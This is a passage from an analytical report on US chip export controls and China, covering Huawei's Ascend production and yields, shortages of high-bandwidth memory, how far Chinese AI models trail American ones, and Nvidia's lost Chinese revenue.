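Some sources count Huawei's output in dies and others in finished accelerators, so the figures are easy to misread. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies, including existing stock. The 910C and the newer 950 both use two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 accelerators, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

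Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million by the memory they use:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls the smuggled quantities speculative. If the division is roughly right, only 16% of Huawei's accelerators this year contain Chinese HBM.

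Huawei's new chip, the 950, is slower than the 910C, which it replaces. It performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C and about 15,800 for the H100. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the slowdown is yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and each measured about 665 mm². Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, and it cut the 950's dies to about 400 mm².

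A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The share of working dies is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of dies would work at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. SMIC's real yields are not public, but Tom's Hardware reports that its 7-nanometre process gives substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's. Tom's Hardware also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC for similar processes.

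Wafers are no longer the tightest limit on quantity. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and thinks a large increase in Ascend production would need at most 20,000 of them. Phone chips and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, also compete for that capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026.

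High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was devoting only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

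Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output in 2026 has nearly 200 times the computing power of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. In 2028 the gap would be about 100 times, as Nvidia would have only 11 times as much HBM but get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. More Chinese memory therefore helps Huawei, but its slower chips cancel much of the gain.

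### Plans older than the controls

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Huawei released CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's domestic chip production to years before the AI boom. Huawei would be selling accelerators today even without the 2022 controls.

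October 2022 is an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of the restrictions, because some earlier Chinese investment was already a response to American controls. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and put SMIC on the Entity List the same year.

The clearest change since then is in who buys Chinese chips. Chinese internet companies had little reason to accept slower hardware and immature software while they could order Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek now plans a large Huawei order for a data centre of roughly one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The details come from unnamed sources, and the site may not open until late 2027 or 2028.

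Huawei also designed its products around the shortages. It gave the 950PR slower memory and aimed it at reading the user's prompt, the part of inference that needs the least bandwidth. This choice makes sense only for a company that cannot get enough HBM. Huawei's new factories and its chipmaking-tool company, SiCarrier, are harder to attribute to the controls. The controls made them more urgent, but Beijing would probably have financed some of them anyway.

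### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, but its result agrees with Epoch AI's.

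The gap may have narrowed in 2026. Since January, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, and most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in an independent index, behind two American models, according to the analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That was a strong claim to base on one release, and American developers have since released newer models.

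Even a seven-month gap is small compared with the difference in hardware, partly because the final training run of a good model can be modest. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that K3 needed about 2.4×10²⁵ operations because it uses only a small part of its network for each word, though he had to guess the amount of training data. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. He adds that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a developer uses for a model. A company short of chips can therefore still train one strong model, but it can try fewer ideas first and serve fewer customers afterwards.

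Chinese developers complain of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. He was raising money at the time, and the transcript is unofficial.

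Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, where he estimates one Nvidia chip does the work of three to five Ascends. For training the largest models, he puts the ratio at eight or ten to one. Sixteen thousand Ascends could plausibly run DeepSeek's models for its users and do much of the refining that follows a model's main training run, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's main run.

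Developers disclose little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of top models. Among notable laboratories, only China's Zhipu documented training on Ascend chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the chips were not necessarily smuggled, because the companies could have rented them abroad.

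The best evidence of large-scale training on Chinese hardware comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham calculates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations and could have finished in about 33 days if the chips worked at 30% of their rated speed. Meituan has not disclosed the actual duration or failure rate, and the model performs worse than the leading models. Meituan's description of the chips fits Huawei's 910B, so some of the "domestic" accelerators may contain dies that TSMC made.

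According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main platform for training V5, which it hopes to finish in 2027.

### The cost to American suppliers

Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Jensen Huang later said its share had dropped to zero. That is a slight exaggeration, since Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. Those sales made up only 2% of its revenue that quarter, whereas China had provided 13% in the year to January 2025.

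Nvidia has grown fast without China. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives total revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, slightly more than double the year before, and a forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter that assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. If China had kept its 13% share and Nvidia's other sales had stayed the same, Chinese customers would have spent about $17 billion in the October quarter. This is an upper estimate of the loss, because Nvidia could not have made all those extra chips.

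Other American suppliers were less able to make up for lost Chinese business. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han et al., 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls of any kind. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value as their share prices fell, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing declined. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. The study found no evidence that they replaced the lost relationships with partners at home or in friendly countries. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, but the declines in profitability and employment suggest that the businesses suffered actual harm.

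Some foreign toolmakers have gained. The Dutch company Besi makes machines for bonding chips on top of one another, and US rules do not cover these machines. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers accounted for roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in the first six months of 2025 and 45% in the last three months.

### A preserved lead or a new competitor

Supporters and critics of the controls draw on different parts of this record.

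| | Controls preserved a lead | Controls built a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Huawei's unit output nearly doubled in a year |
| Chip performance | Nvidia's lead grows from about 7 times to 17 by 2027 | Three to five Ascends replace one Nvidia chip for running models |
| Chinese market | H200 prices tripled in a year, a sign of scarcity | Nvidia's share fell from 66% to almost nothing |
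| Models | American models have led since 2023 | A Chinese model ranked third in July 2026 |

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites chip performance and production to argue that Huawei is falling further behind and that the controls should stay. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a future in which Chinese customers and programmers have settled on domestic suppliers and have no reason to return to Nvidia.

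Most of these figures are compatible, because Huawei can dominate the Chinese market and still make very little by world standards. The argument is partly about two different kinds of control. Stopping Nvidia from selling to China gives Huawei more customers, while denying Huawei access to TSMC's factories, Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory reduces what it can sell them. With free access to those suppliers, Huawei would very probably be making more and better accelerators. The critics therefore have a good case against restricting Nvidia's sales but a weak one against the controls on chipmaking.

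The two sides do disagree about how fast Chinese output will grow. Geopolitechs points to three new Huawei factories, whose combined capacity would exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines. Epoch AI expects the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's output however many wafers it has. In an optimistic scenario, China increases its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But that single year's output would also be four to six times all the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use today. The United States could therefore keep its lead in quantity while China has ample computing power for many military and commercial purposes.

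Huawei's production in 2027 should show its dependence on foreign parts more clearly than production in any year so far, because most of the stockpiled foreign memory will be gone. If Huawei matches this year's 880,000 H100-equivalents mainly with Chinese parts, the memory shortage is less serious than Epoch AI believes. A sharp fall would mean that much of Huawei's recent growth depended on foreign parts bought before the controls took effect or obtained despite them.
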